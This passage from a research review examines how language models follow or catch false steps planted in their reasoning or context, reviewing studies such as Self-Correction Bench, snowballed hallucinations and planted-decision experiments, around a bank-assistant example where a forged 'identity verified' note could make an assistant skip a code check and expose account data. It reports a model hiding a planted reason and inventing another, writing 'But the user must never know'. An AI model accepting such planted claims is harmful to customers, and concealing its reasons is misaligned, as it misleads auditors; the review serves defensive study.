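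The same argument applies to a planted claim of verification. If people in a model's training text mostly wrote "identity verified" after verifying someone's identity, the sentence was good evidence of a check there. An attacker writes it whether or not a check took place, so it is no longer evidence, but a model that has only learned to predict text would give it the usual weight. The error shrinks when the context shows whether a check took place. At the bank, the log of tool calls could show this, provided the model gives the log more weight than the note.

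### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how often models accept a false step. A model might leave an error alone because it cannot recognise it, so Tsui presented each error in two conditions. In the internal condition, he placed the error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. In the external condition, he put the same text in the user's message and let the model reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it in its own turn but does not use it.

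He called this gap the self-correction blind spot. For a model M and an error e,

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in M's turn, e) / P(correct | error in user's message, e),

where "correct" means that the model reaches the right final answer. The value is set to zero if the model never corrects the user's error. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of errors in users' messages on one set of problems and from 1.9% of those in its own turn. Its blind spot there was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%.

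The benchmark has three sets of problems. The simplest contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another has 1,313 school-level word problems, each with a mistake that a language model inserted into the solution. The hardest has 448 mathematics problems with model-written solutions that contain genuine errors. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The average accuracies behind that figure are below, along with the effect of adding a single word after the error.

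| Condition | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

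Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. The models could evidently already correct the error. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the result does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct step.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off corrected 0.4%. The internal condition requires prefills, which most closed models do not accept, but Tsui tested two that did. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. Sonnet 4's blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of users' errors but 42.7% of its own. Four open models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and tracking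 shuffled objects.

The 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in use. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The artificial design is still the relevant one for planted premises, because there too someone else has put the error in the model's turn.

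Reasoning models did much better. Their blind spot was small and in some cases negative, meaning they corrected errors in their own turn more often than errors in the user's message. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Its average accuracy on errors in its own turn was 4.5% with the mode off, 79.3% with the mode off and "Wait" appended, and 89.4% with the mode on. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, began 77% of its continuations on the harder mathematics problems with "Wait" unprompted.

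This is more encouraging about false calculations than about false reports of checks. A model can find every error in the benchmark by working through the question again, but it cannot discover by reasoning alone that the note at the bank is false.

### Moving the claim out of the trace

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) later applied the comparison to agents in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong claim into an agent's written thoughts and kept the tasks in which the agent failed to correct it over the next two turns. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the agent's thoughts. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy as a user message, a tool result or a system message labelled as memory.

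The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside placement significantly increased how often the agent named and rejected the claim. The best placement in each of those ten raised the rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B named and rejected the claim in 16.7% of mathematics tasks at baseline and in 70.0% when the copy was in the memory message.

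Chen and colleagues also repeated the claim inside the agent's thoughts, to test whether a second copy helps just by drawing attention to it. That added only 6.7 points, which was not significant. Setting the copy apart with brackets or a neutral label, but without an outside role, raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate to between 33.3% and 40.0%. Part of the effect therefore comes from setting the claim apart, but a larger part comes from the role.

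Naming an error is a strict standard, because agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Where the claim was placed made no significant difference to final answers. A separate test measured whether agents adopted the claim. On mathematics tasks it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in 83.3% of cases when the claim appeared in its own thoughts. When the claim came from an outside role, the model adopted it in at most 3.3% of cases, no more often than when no claim was planted. But adding one sentence that told the agent to treat its memory as true and not verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%. A bank that instructs its assistant to rely on saved notes may be giving it much the same instruction.

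Reasoning models in this study differed in how often they named the error. DeepSeek-R1 named it in every condition of a small test. Gpt-oss-20b named it in 76.7% of cases at baseline, and the outside roles did not significantly raise that rate. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, named it in 53.3% of cases, and the memory message raised that by 30 percentage points. Reasoning training evidently does not guarantee that a model will flag a wrong step when asked to look for one.

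*Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies the asymmetry by having a fresh session review the output of an earlier one. The fresh session is expected to treat that text as external, but the study did not measure the blind spot directly.

These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs role tags. But moving text into the user's message also changes the model's next task. The model now has to begin a new reply, and its training has covered replying to other people's mistakes well. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate role from position and limits his claim accordingly. A model could therefore have a blind spot without confusing roles or attributing the error to anyone.

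He also looked for the difference inside two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. He recorded the hidden states at the last token of each error and took the average difference between the internal and external conditions. When Llama-3.1-8B processed word problems with errors in its own turn, subtracting this difference raised its accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, whereas a random change of the same size had no effect. So the internal representation of role affects whether the model corrects an error, but it explains only part of the gap, since accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on final-layer hidden states, but it could not predict which individual errors an agent would correct.

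### Few corrections in the training text

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several public datasets. In five sets of ordinary instruction data, the median example contained none, and 95% contained at most one. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because these appear to be counts per example and reasoning traces are much longer. The list also includes "But" and "No", which have many other uses.

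Changing the training provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had learned a general habit rather than the answers to this kind of problem. The experiment used one small model, and the traces may have taught it other useful habits, such as working at greater length.

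*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives produce a model that makes errors even if its training data contain none. A model trained on flawless solutions will therefore still need to correct its mistakes, but it will have seen few examples of how to do so.

### Rewards for the answer

Post-training also rewards models for their outputs, and its effect on self-correction depends on what earns the reward. People comparing two answers tend to prefer a polished one to one that makes a mistake and takes it back, so training on their preferences would discourage visible corrections. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer still gives full reward to a model that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, so it can make recovery more common. Tsui credits this kind of training for the frequent corrections in the output of reasoning models.

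The evidence here is less direct. Two of the models Tsui tested had learned from about 600,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models they were built on. They learned by imitating the traces, not through rewards of their own. The traces are therefore enough to teach the habit of checking earlier steps, but the result doesn't show how much rewards contributed to that habit in the first place. An experiment that kept the training text fixed and varied only the reward would be more informative.

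Rewarding a model for its final answer could also discourage checking. A check uses tokens and adds no reward when the earlier step was right, as it usually is. If a bank trained its assistant to resolve customers' requests and the reward depended only on whether the balance was correct, the assistant could accept the false note and get the full reward. This is a conjecture that none of these experiments tests.

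### Consistency and snowballing errors

An older explanation is that models continue a text in a way that fits what is already there. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 before reasoning models existed. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time. When the answer was wrong, as it often was, they then justified it with a false claim.

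GPT-4 once answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called these claims snowballed hallucinations and concluded that the models produced them to stay consistent with the earlier verdict, since they evidently had the knowledge to avoid them. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the prime-number questions asked only about false factors, and a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised a model's score.

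Asking the models to think step by step made them far more accurate, but they still sometimes built on their own errors. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. For instance, an error in the third step of a route led to an invented flight later in the same step. A planted premise could start the same process, except that an attacker would choose the first error.

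A tendency toward consistency and a lack of corrections in training could both lead a model to build on earlier steps. Most documents do not contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, so a model trained to predict them should learn to agree with what came before. Training on traces full of corrections changes this tendency, but ordinary instruction data does little to change it. Consistency may even explain why "Wait" prompts a model to correct itself, since writers usually take something back after that word and a correction is therefore the continuation that fits. Tsui found that "Wait" barely moves the hidden states along the direction associated with role. He suspects that its effect comes from an association learned in pretraining, but he did not identify the mechanism.

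### The spectral account

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a mathematical theory in place of these partial explanations. They ask how a small disturbance in a model's hidden state grows or shrinks as the model generates text. If hₜ is the hidden state at step t, the matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small change at one step affects the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives

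F_T = J_T × … × J₂ × J₁,

which carries a disturbance from the start to the end. The spectral radius ρ of this matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When the matrix is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and some of them grow if ρ is above 1.

The theory assumes that each Jₜ has bounded size, that the hidden state develops as hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, x₍<t₎), where f is differentiable and x₍<t₎ is the earlier text, and that no other eigenvalue equals the largest. A fourth assumption, which limits the size of reinforcement learning updates, matters only for a separate result about training. The main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. The argument is that an internal error then persists or grows until it shapes the model's own predictions, so the model cannot detect it, while an external error enters as fixed text and does not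 go through this process.

That last step does not match the experiment it is supposed to explain. In Self-Correction Bench, the internal error is fixed text too, because the researcher wrote it into the model's turn. The two conditions differ in role and position, and the theory has no term for either. The proof also does not establish that a growing disturbance is harder to detect. A strong trace of an error in the hidden states might make the error easier to find, and a disturbance that dies out may leave nothing to detect.

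The assumed form of the hidden state is also wrong for a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a separate running sum for each position in the text. Attention passes information between positions, giving each token direct access to all the earlier ones. A chain of matrices from each token to the next leaves out these direct routes, through which a planted premise would mostly influence later tokens.

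A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". It gives such a word a strength κ, which measures how much it disturbs the hidden state, and states that the word triggers correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The proof derives the opposite inequality and then reverses it without a valid reason. The threshold is positive only when ρ < 1, and under the main theorem there is then no blind spot to remove. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous for ρ ≥ 1. To show that the threshold accounts for the effect of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, although they report 1.22 and 1.31 for the two text models with a large blind spot.

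The tests are weak evidence for the theory. Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ for four text models and several image and video generators. Models trained on ordinary examples had values above 1 and blind spots of around 60%, while the two they class as trained with reinforcement learning had values below 1 and blind spots under 10%. Any quantity that separated the two groups would fit this pattern equally well. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the reported error of 3.2% is for a line fitted to the data, not for the theorem's predictions.

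Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four text models, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 mostly different models. The paper's own measurements for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. One of the two models in the reinforcement learning group is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and those distilled models learned by imitating traces. This undercuts the paper's claim that reinforcement learning is necessary, as does Tsui's success with fine-tuning alone. Measured independently, ρ might still be a useful diagnostic, but neither the proofs nor the tests support the claim that it causes the blind spot.

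### Why reliance on earlier steps is useful

A reasoning trace is useful because each step can build on earlier ones, but this also lets a false step spread. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, no transformer can determine in a single step whether a route exists through a sufficiently large network of flights. Writing down intermediate results and building on them lets a model spread the work over many steps. In their experiments, GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly when it gave its answer first. With step-by-step prompting, errors disappeared on the questions about senators and fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights.

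Those gains depend on using earlier results without deriving them again. If a task takes 100 steps and the model rederives every earlier step before each new one, it performs 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 derivations instead of 100, and the additional text soon fills its context. The model would still rely on earlier text, because each new derivation becomes an earlier step once it is written. An agent would also have to repeat its actions. The bank's assistant would send the customer another code before every lookup, and it would have no more reason to rely on its record of that code than on its record of the previous one.

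## When a false step is followed and when it is caught

When researchers plant false steps in a model's reasoning, how often the model follows them varies widely between experiments. In one, a short planted passage removed an item from most of the answers that would normally have included it. In another, nine models recovered from nearly everything the researchers inserted. In a third, several of those nine models often failed to recover, so the choice of model cannot explain all of the variation. The results depend more on what the researchers planted, where they put it and which problems they used.

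### A planted decision

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, edited reasoning traces directly to test whether a trace influences the answer or merely accompanies it. They wrote 50 questions asking for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century or the most famous beverage companies. These questions have no single right answer, but models answer them consistently. Einstein, for instance, appears in over 99% of the lists of scientists.

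The researchers planted a short first-person passage in the trace, containing an instruction to leave out the expected item and a reason for doing so. A plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The extreme reason was hatred of humans. Three open-weight models answered each question 100 times under each condition, giving 45,000 answers.

| Answers that included the expected item | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
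|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Plausible reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |

The question was the same in all three conditions, so the planted text must have caused the drop. The quality of the reason seems to have mattered little. The two Qwen models followed both plausible and extreme reasons most of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme ones more often. The extreme passages also used more forceful wording and repeated the ban at the end, which may explain why they worked better.

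DeepSeek-R1 resisted much more on some questions than on others. In a smaller test, Hao and colleagues varied the length of the list, since a longer list leaves more room for the item to return. Even in lists of eight, the item appeared only 48% of the time with a plausible reason and 27% with an extreme one. Some figures in their preprint's appendix do not fit the main results. For Qwen3-8B with plausible reasons, the appendix gives a median drop of 58 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 13.9%, though the effect is large on either figure.

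A list without Einstein is strange, but nothing in the question contradicts it. The model has no calculation to redo and no fact to test. The planted passage is in effect a decision someone else has made for the model, and the experiment shows that models usually carry out such decisions.

### Explaining the omission afterwards

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had not mentioned the missing item. Another language model judged the explanations, counting one as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented that reason as part of the questioned model's own decision. On a sample of 500 explanations, the judge's labels matched the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time.

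| Explanations that disclosed the planted reason | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Control: an obvious factual reason | 97.3% | 98.7% | 95.2% |

When models did not disclose the reason, they often made up another, such as a wish to cover a wider range of fields. The control used an item that plainly did not belong in the list. Newton, for example, lived too early to be a 20th-century scientist, and the planted text gave that as the reason for leaving him out. Hao and colleagues take the high disclosure rates in the control as proof that their method can detect disclosure. The control shows that the judge recognises a matching reason, but any model asked why Newton is missing would probably give his dates, whether or not it had read the planted text. The control therefore provides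 little evidence about whether models consult their earlier trace when they explain themselves.

The reported disclosure rates may also be too low. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every answer with planted text, although some of those answers had included the item. If every disclosure came from an answer that left it out, DeepSeek-R1's rate among those answers would be 5.1/73.6, or about 7%, for extreme reasons and 35.3/56.4, or about 63%, for plausible ones. The finding that models hide extreme reasons still holds after this correction, but the finding for plausible reasons is much less secure.

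In the preprint's sample conversations, the planted text was still in the context when the follow-up question arrived. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the hatred of humans, planned a more respectable explanation and wrote, "But the user must never know." The system prompt in these conversations described the trace as private and visible to users only with the model's permission, which may have made the model more likely to hide the reason.

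Hao and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B's hidden states along a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user. Just before the explanation began, the average value was +0.250 when the model went on to withhold the planted reason, −0.291 when it went on to disclose it, and −0.260 when nothing was planted. The difference preceded the explanation, so it was not a by-product of the wording. However, Qwen3-8B disclosed an extreme reason in only about 1% of 5,000 cases, so the average for disclosure is based on roughly 50 explanations.

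The position of the planted text affected where the model's output placed responsibility. In a case study on DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues asked for the five most important American presidents and planted a passage against Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. The passage described leaving him out as the model's own decision. Lincoln was missing from the list every time. When the passage was in the user's message, the answer attributed the omission to the user's request. When it was in the system prompt, the trace attributed it to "the assistant's think section". The output treated the decision as the model's own only when the passage was in the trace. In the last two cases, the answer gave an invented historical reason. The case study used one question and one model, but the result fits the evidence that models treat the same text differently depending on its role.

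At the bank, an auditor might ask the assistant why it sent no code. A note saying the customer has already passed the check is a respectable reason, so the assistant would have less reason to hide it than the models had to hide hatred of humans. The assistant might then admit that it relied on the note, but its answer might not reveal that the note was false. The stored trace and the log of tool calls are more reliable evidence than the assistant's explanation.

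### One digit in a long multiplication

In March 2025, early in the history of reasoning models, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) planted a false result instead of a decision. For *Process or Result?*, they took a correct reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, changed digits in its results and sent it back with the question. They pasted the altered reasoning into the user's message and introduced it as the model's previous thought, so this is forged reasoning rather than a direct edit of the trace. They tested a model only on problems it had first solved correctly without the altered text.

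In their main example, the question was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. The correct product is 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit, which made it 159,973,389,714,262, exactly one million too high. DeepSeek-R1 then worked through the multiplication again in its answer, splitting the second number into parts and adding up the results:

| Part of 4,133,991 | Part × 38,697,082 | DeepSeek-R1's running total |
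|---|---|---|
| 4,000,000 | 154,788,328,000,000 | 154,788,328,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,869,708,200,000 | 158,658,036,200,000 |
| 30,000 | 1,160,912,460,000 | 159,818,948,660,000 |
| 3,000 | 116,091,246,000 | 159,935,039,906,000 |
| 900 | 34,827,373,800 | 159,969,867,279,800 |
| 90 | 3,482,737,380 | 159,973,350,017,180 |
| 1 | 38,697,082 | 159,973,389,714,262 |

Every running total is correct except the last. Adding 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180 gives the true product, but the model wrote the planted one, even though it had done all the work needed to expose the error.

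Cui and colleagues measured this with a compromising rate. If D is the number of digits they altered and C is the number of altered digits that reappear in the model's answer, then

r = D / (2D − C).

When one digit is altered, r is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if it does not. Answers with more severe errors get a score of 2, which mixes two kinds of failure. In one such case, DeepSeek-R1 listed all seven partial products correctly but left the last one out of the sum, so its answer was wrong but was not the planted one.

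They then tried three ways of asking for a check. The first told the model that the earlier reasoning might contain errors. The second told it that the reasoning did contain errors and that it should ignore them. The third added a supplied opening to the model's answer that committed it to reconsidering. On word problems with one altered digit, an average score R corresponds to an adoption rate of 2R − 1, assuming no answer scored 2. The published scores then give these approximate rates:

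| Model | No request | Errors possible | Errors present | Errors present, with supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| o1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Doubao | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

Asking for a check helped two models, made no difference to two others and seems to have made o3-mini worse. There were only six word problems, so a single answer can change these rates a lot, and the researchers assessed much of the output by hand. DeepSeek-R1 returned no final answer on three of the six. Sending the model its own unaltered reasoning could also trigger this failure, so the false digit was not the cause.

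The size of the alteration and the time spent reasoning help explain why models adopted the planted result. Models caught larger alterations more often, presumably because a rough estimate can expose them. They also tended to spend less time reasoning when they had the altered trace, in some cases over 60% less. Cui and colleagues point out that a proper check should take longer than solving the problem from scratch, because the model has to solve it and then compare the results. On the word problems they timed, o3-mini took longer than it had originally, while DeepSeek-R1 took less time and was less resistant to the planted result.

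### A bad step in a sound trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They let each of nine open-weight models write its own correct trace, cut the trace off at a chosen point, altered it and had the same model continue. To choose the points, they split the trace into steps R₁, …, Rₙ and gave step i the position

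tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|),

where |R| is the length of a step in characters. They intervened at the steps closest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the trace.

The researchers altered the traces in seven ways. Two changes were harmless in principle: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing the whole trace up to that point. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were adversarial and inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of a chain of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The study used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The model produced eight continuations of each altered trace, for a total of about 2.9 million across the study.

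The main measure is majority robustness, which a model meets on an altered trace if at least five of its eight continuations reach the correct answer. The models recovered in most cases, and several had near-perfect scores. Early changes did more damage than late ones. Larger models generally recovered better, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest.

Majority robustness hides occasional failures, however. If each continuation is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

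P(K ≥ 5) = Σₖ C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ,

where K is the number of correct continuations, the sum runs over k from 5 to 8, and C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k continuations out of eight. With p = 0.9, the chance of passing is 99.5%. With p = 0.7, it is still about 81%. A model that follows a false step one time in ten would therefore look almost perfect. That may be acceptable for measuring ability, but an attacker at the bank needs the assistant to fail only once.

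In a separate test on the logic problems, the researchers measured the accuracy of individual continuations. After one wrong step planted 30% of the way through the reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy was 63.4%, and the other eight each reached at least 94%. They then planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 45.6%, while the others scored between 84.9% and 99.1%.

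Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's altered trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's traces. The smallest model recovered in 67.1% of cases with QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% with its own. Recovery therefore depended far more on the model that continued the trace than on the model that wrote it. On these problems, at least, models were not clearly better at spotting a bad step in their own traces than in another model's.

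Another language model wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, but it did not always make them wrong. In one published example, the problem says that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number 12 less than 9N. The supposedly wrong step states that 500 + N is 12 less than 9N, which is correct. If many of these steps were correct, the recovery rate for them would be too high. The published example of an invented fact is false, and the tested model rejected it.

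### Starting from a bad trace

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prefilled the start of the trace with unhelpful text and let the model continue, so it had no sound steps to return to. The text was contentless rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. The main tests used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on questions in mathematics, science and programming.

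They first showed the models the same texts and asked whether each was helpful. The larger models almost always recognised unrelated reasoning as unhelpful. All of them were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, and worse at this than at solving the questions from scratch. This is understandable, since a model has to find the mistake or solve the problem itself to reject a wrong solution.

Even reasoning that models could recognise as unhelpful misled them when it was in the trace. Accuracy fell for every kind of text, and in the worst case the models lost 92% of their original accuracy. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, but here it also appears in reasoning models.

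Larger models were not always more accurate either. When the researchers used only the first 10% of an unrelated trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Larger models were more likely to continue with the unrelated topic.

The same pattern appeared when Yang and colleagues planted harmful requests in the trace of a model that was answering a harmless question. The smallest model in each family resisted best. When they put the harmful requests in the user's message instead, the larger distilled models resisted better than the smaller ones. A developer who tests only user messages could therefore conclude that a larger model is safer, even though it is worse at resisting planted reasoning.

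### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery in their experiment to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". After a planted paragraph about slavery and the Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it. To measure doubt, the researchers had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. In ordinary traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes, especially the noisy and hostile ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that later reached the correct answer.

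Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It turned the hesitant trace into confident prose, and the model continued in that style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the continuation. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy of all seven changes, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. This would be a concern at the bank if compaction or a memory system rewrote a hesitant trace as a clean summary, which might keep the facts but drop the cues to check them.

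The evidence that the loss of doubt caused the loss of accuracy is weaker. A paraphrase changes other aspects of style too, and it rewrote the whole trace up to that point, whereas the other changes affected only one step. A judge model also found that 7% of the sampled mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the sampled logic ones were not fully equivalent to the original. Adding "Wait" after the change is a more direct test of doubt. On the logic problems, it raised majority robustness by 3.0 percentage points after an early paraphrase but by only 0.2 after a late one.

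For wrong steps and invented facts, "Wait" added about one point or less, probably because most models already recovered from them. The largest gain was 20.5 points, for unrelated reasoning at the 10% mark. For the average to rise that much, it must have started at 79.5% or lower, so early unrelated reasoning must have derailed the models on at least a fifth of the logic problems, a weakness that the overall result obscures. On this kind of planted text, the study's results are closer to those of Yang and colleagues than its conclusion suggests.

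Expressions of doubt do not help if they concern the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning had been given a short opening from an unrelated problem. In 16 of the successes, the model stopped and realised it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it recovered only when writing the answer, and in five it was right by chance. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model also re-examined its work at least once, but it checked its steps within the unrelated problem without noticing that the problem was the wrong one.

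This may explain why general requests for a check have so little effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the planted text with a sentence that began "But wait" prompted the model to look again but did not tell it what to compare. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds of planted text. Even after the larger gains, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved without planted text.

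Recovery also takes more text. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more after a wrong step and 53% to 665% more after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error itself did not cause the increase. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven models by 22% to 62%, which fits the idea that they checked less, but it more than tripled the length of the other two models' traces.

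A harness could flag a sudden increase in a trace's length as a sign that something has disturbed it. But a trace that shows no such increase may still have been disturbed, because the models in Cui and colleagues' experiment often reasoned for less time when they accepted a planted result.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the researchers planted | Surrounding steps | Can the model work out the answer again? | How they chose the problems | Usual outcome |
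|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | A decision with a reason | A neutral opening | There is no single right answer | Lists that nearly always include one item | Followed |
| Cui and colleagues | An altered result | Correct working | Yes, with a long calculation | The tested model had solved them | Often followed |
| Yang and colleagues | A long or short piece of bad reasoning | None of the model's own | Yes | Standard test questions, with no requirement that every model solve them | Often followed |
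| Von Recum and colleagues | Mostly a single step | The model's own correct steps | Yes | All nine models had solved them | Caught |

The choice of problems makes von Recum and colleagues' results look better. They kept only problems that every model had solved, including the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Such problems must be fairly easy for a model twenty times that size, which can solve them again without much help from the damaged trace. Yang and colleagues instead excluded easy questions when collecting wrong solutions. They took the solutions from a small, error-prone model and dropped every question it answered correctly in all five attempts.

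Selection cannot be the whole explanation, though. The models in Yang and colleagues' experiment solved over 70% of the questions when nothing was planted. Planting removed up to 92% of that accuracy, so the models must have failed many questions they could otherwise solve. Cui and colleagues also confirmed beforehand that a model could solve each problem, and several models still adopted the altered result.

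The surrounding steps probably account for more of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and some of the same models recovered well in the first study and badly in the second. In the first, a model usually had its own correct work before the planted step and could resume from there. In the second, the whole trace was misleading. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes did more damage, which is consistent with this explanation because an early change leaves less sound reasoning to return to.

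The altered multiplication, which seems to be a counterexample because all its surrounding steps were correct, had its false figure at the end, where no later step depended on it. A wrong step in the middle of a solution is more likely to cause a problem, such as an equation with no whole-number solution, that can lead the model back to the error. A false final result causes no such problem unless the model compares it with its own calculation, which DeepSeek-R1 evidently did not do properly.

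To catch a false step by reasoning alone, a model must therefore be able to work out the answer again, actually do so, and trust its own result over the planted one. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the model could not check the planted step this way, because a decision to leave Einstein out is neither true nor false. A model can reject such a decision as unreasonable or contrary to what the user wants, but cannot refute it by calculation.

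That experiment also uses different questions from the others, so it cannot isolate the effect of planting a decision instead of a fact. A better test would keep the same list questions and vary only the planted text. One version could contain a decision to leave Einstein out, and another a false claim that he did all his work before 1900. If models followed the decision but corrected the date, the difference between decisions and facts would matter even when the questions are the same. None of the four studies made this comparison.

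The false note at the bank lacks most of the conditions that helped models recover. No calculation can test it, the steps around it may all be sound, and looking up the balance will not contradict it. The note is worded as a fact but works much like a decision, because a model that accepts it will skip the verification code and show the account data.

None of the seven changes that von Recum and colleagues made inserts a claim of earlier verification. The closest is the invented mathematical fact, which a model can test against the problem it was given. The high recovery rates they found are therefore not evidence that models would recover as often from a claim that someone has already done a check.

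## What a claim of earlier verification adds

A false fact, such as a wrong phone number for the customer, can mislead the bank's assistant without changing its procedure. The assistant still has to send a code, and it may discover the error while preparing to send it.

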